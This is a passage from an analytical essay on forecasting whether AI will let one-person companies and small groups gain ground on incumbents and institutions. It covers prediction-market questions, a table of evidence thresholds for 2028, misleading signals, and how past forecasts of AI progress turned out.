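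Public forecasting sites have stricter rules. Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025) stood at 6 percent in November 2025, with 60 forecasters and a deadline of 2030. Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* stood at 37 percent in April 2025. If the yearly chance implied by Metaculus' 6 percent stayed constant, the probability by 2040 would be only about 19 percent, so Manifold's users either expected the yearly chance to grow or were more optimistic from the start. Both forecasts predate the agents of 2026 and may be badly out of date.

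Whether a business counts as a one-person company can depend on how "employee" is defined. The rules of Manifold's question *What will be the first one-person company to reach a $1 billion* disqualify a company that uses contractors as substitutes for employees. Without such a rule, a founder could make a company qualify by moving all other staff to an agency.

A rise from 6 to 20 percent on Metaculus would mean forecasters had roughly quadrupled the odds. The change would usefully summarize the evidence they had seen, but a reader who had already counted that evidence should not count it again.

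### Thresholds to set in advance

The thresholds below are judgment calls. Choosing them now makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later.

| Crux | Measure and how often it appears | Would favor small groups | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines or consent | BEHAVIOR Challenge, yearly so far | 90% full success by 2028 | Below 60% in 2028 |
| Machines or consent | NFIB survey, monthly | Robots improve and complaints about labor fall, without a rise in those about regulation or insurance | Regulation and insurance overtake labor for a year |
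| Gates or evasion | UK Finance's share of attempted fraud that succeeds, yearly | Above 38% two years running | Below 25% two years running |
| Gates or evasion | Epoch AI's gap between open and closed models, updated irregularly | Under 2 months | Over 12 months |
| Incumbents or small groups | Poleg's index, quarterly | Falls for two years | Rises for two more years |
| Incumbents or small groups | Census Bureau survey of AI use by firm size, every two weeks | Firms with under five workers catch up with the largest | The gap doubles |
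| Havens | American and EU rules for banks, whenever they change | Banks may serve a company with no named human in control | Banks must refuse such companies |
| Havens | FATF's list, three times a year | Havens for AI-run companies stay off it until 2030 | FATF lists one for registering them |
| All four | Metaculus' one-employee question, continuously | 20% or more | Below 3% in 2028 |

Some of these results are much stronger evidence than others. Staying off FATF's list is likely under either forecast, for instance, while a change in the banks' rules would be a surprise. The table omits growth in solo businesses because their number can rise without taking sales from large firms.

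### Signals that mislead

A high valuation does not by itself show that a small group has gained power. If investors pay $20 million for 2 percent of a company, the company is worth $1 billion on paper but gets only $20 million to spend, and the investors may demand a veto over major decisions. *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one in five European startups now reach $1 billion within two years. That figure must cover only the few startups that ever reach $1 billion, and it reflects investors' eagerness as well as what the startups can do.

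Companies that sell identity checks have reason to warn of growing fraud whether or not banks are coping, so their warnings are also weak evidence.

A single spectacular crime is weaker evidence that small groups are gaining ground than it seems. Suppose 10,000 groups a year attempt a huge theft. If each has a 1 in 5,000 chance, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If better defenses halve each group's chance, the figure is still 63 percent. Someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance that defenses had not improved should therefore raise that estimate to only about 37 percent after seeing a success. The share of attempts that succeed over several years would be far more useful evidence.

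### How past forecasts about AI turned out

Forecasters have badly misjudged recent AI progress, which matters for anyone setting thresholds for 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

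| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
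| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Economic output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd expected higher scores than most on both tests but still guessed far too low. Cotra's January forecast of how long a software task AI could handle also looked too low already by early March (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

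Revenue forecasts have a less one-sided record. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. The missed capability forecasts are also less independent than they appear, because most of them underestimated the same acceleration.

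### Whether that record helps in predicting institutions

Todd's results give good reason to expect technical limits to fall sooner than most forecasters think, but they are much weaker evidence about gates. The forecasts that held up concerned output and jobs, which depend on how quickly organizations change as well as on what AI can do. AI Forecast Ledger also describes a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

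Forecasts about governments have been wrong in both directions. Davidson and Rees-Mogg wrongly expected taxation to collapse, while Hammond expected Washington to start controlling the leading AI companies later than it did. If forecasters were always too slow, a reader could correct for this by making their dates earlier, but that doesn't work when the errors go both ways.

If Todd's pattern continues and institutions respond no faster than before, small groups will have longer delays to exploit. But faster AI could also alarm governments into acting sooner, as Mythos Preview apparently did, so the delays could get longer or shorter.

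AI forecasters may eventually help. They now match the best people on ordinary questions, but Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A conditional forecast predicts what would follow if something else happened, such as whether fraud would fall if every bank had to check new customers' Social Security numbers with the government. Many important questions about institutions take this form, and forecasts about them are hard to score. If banks never adopt the check, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.
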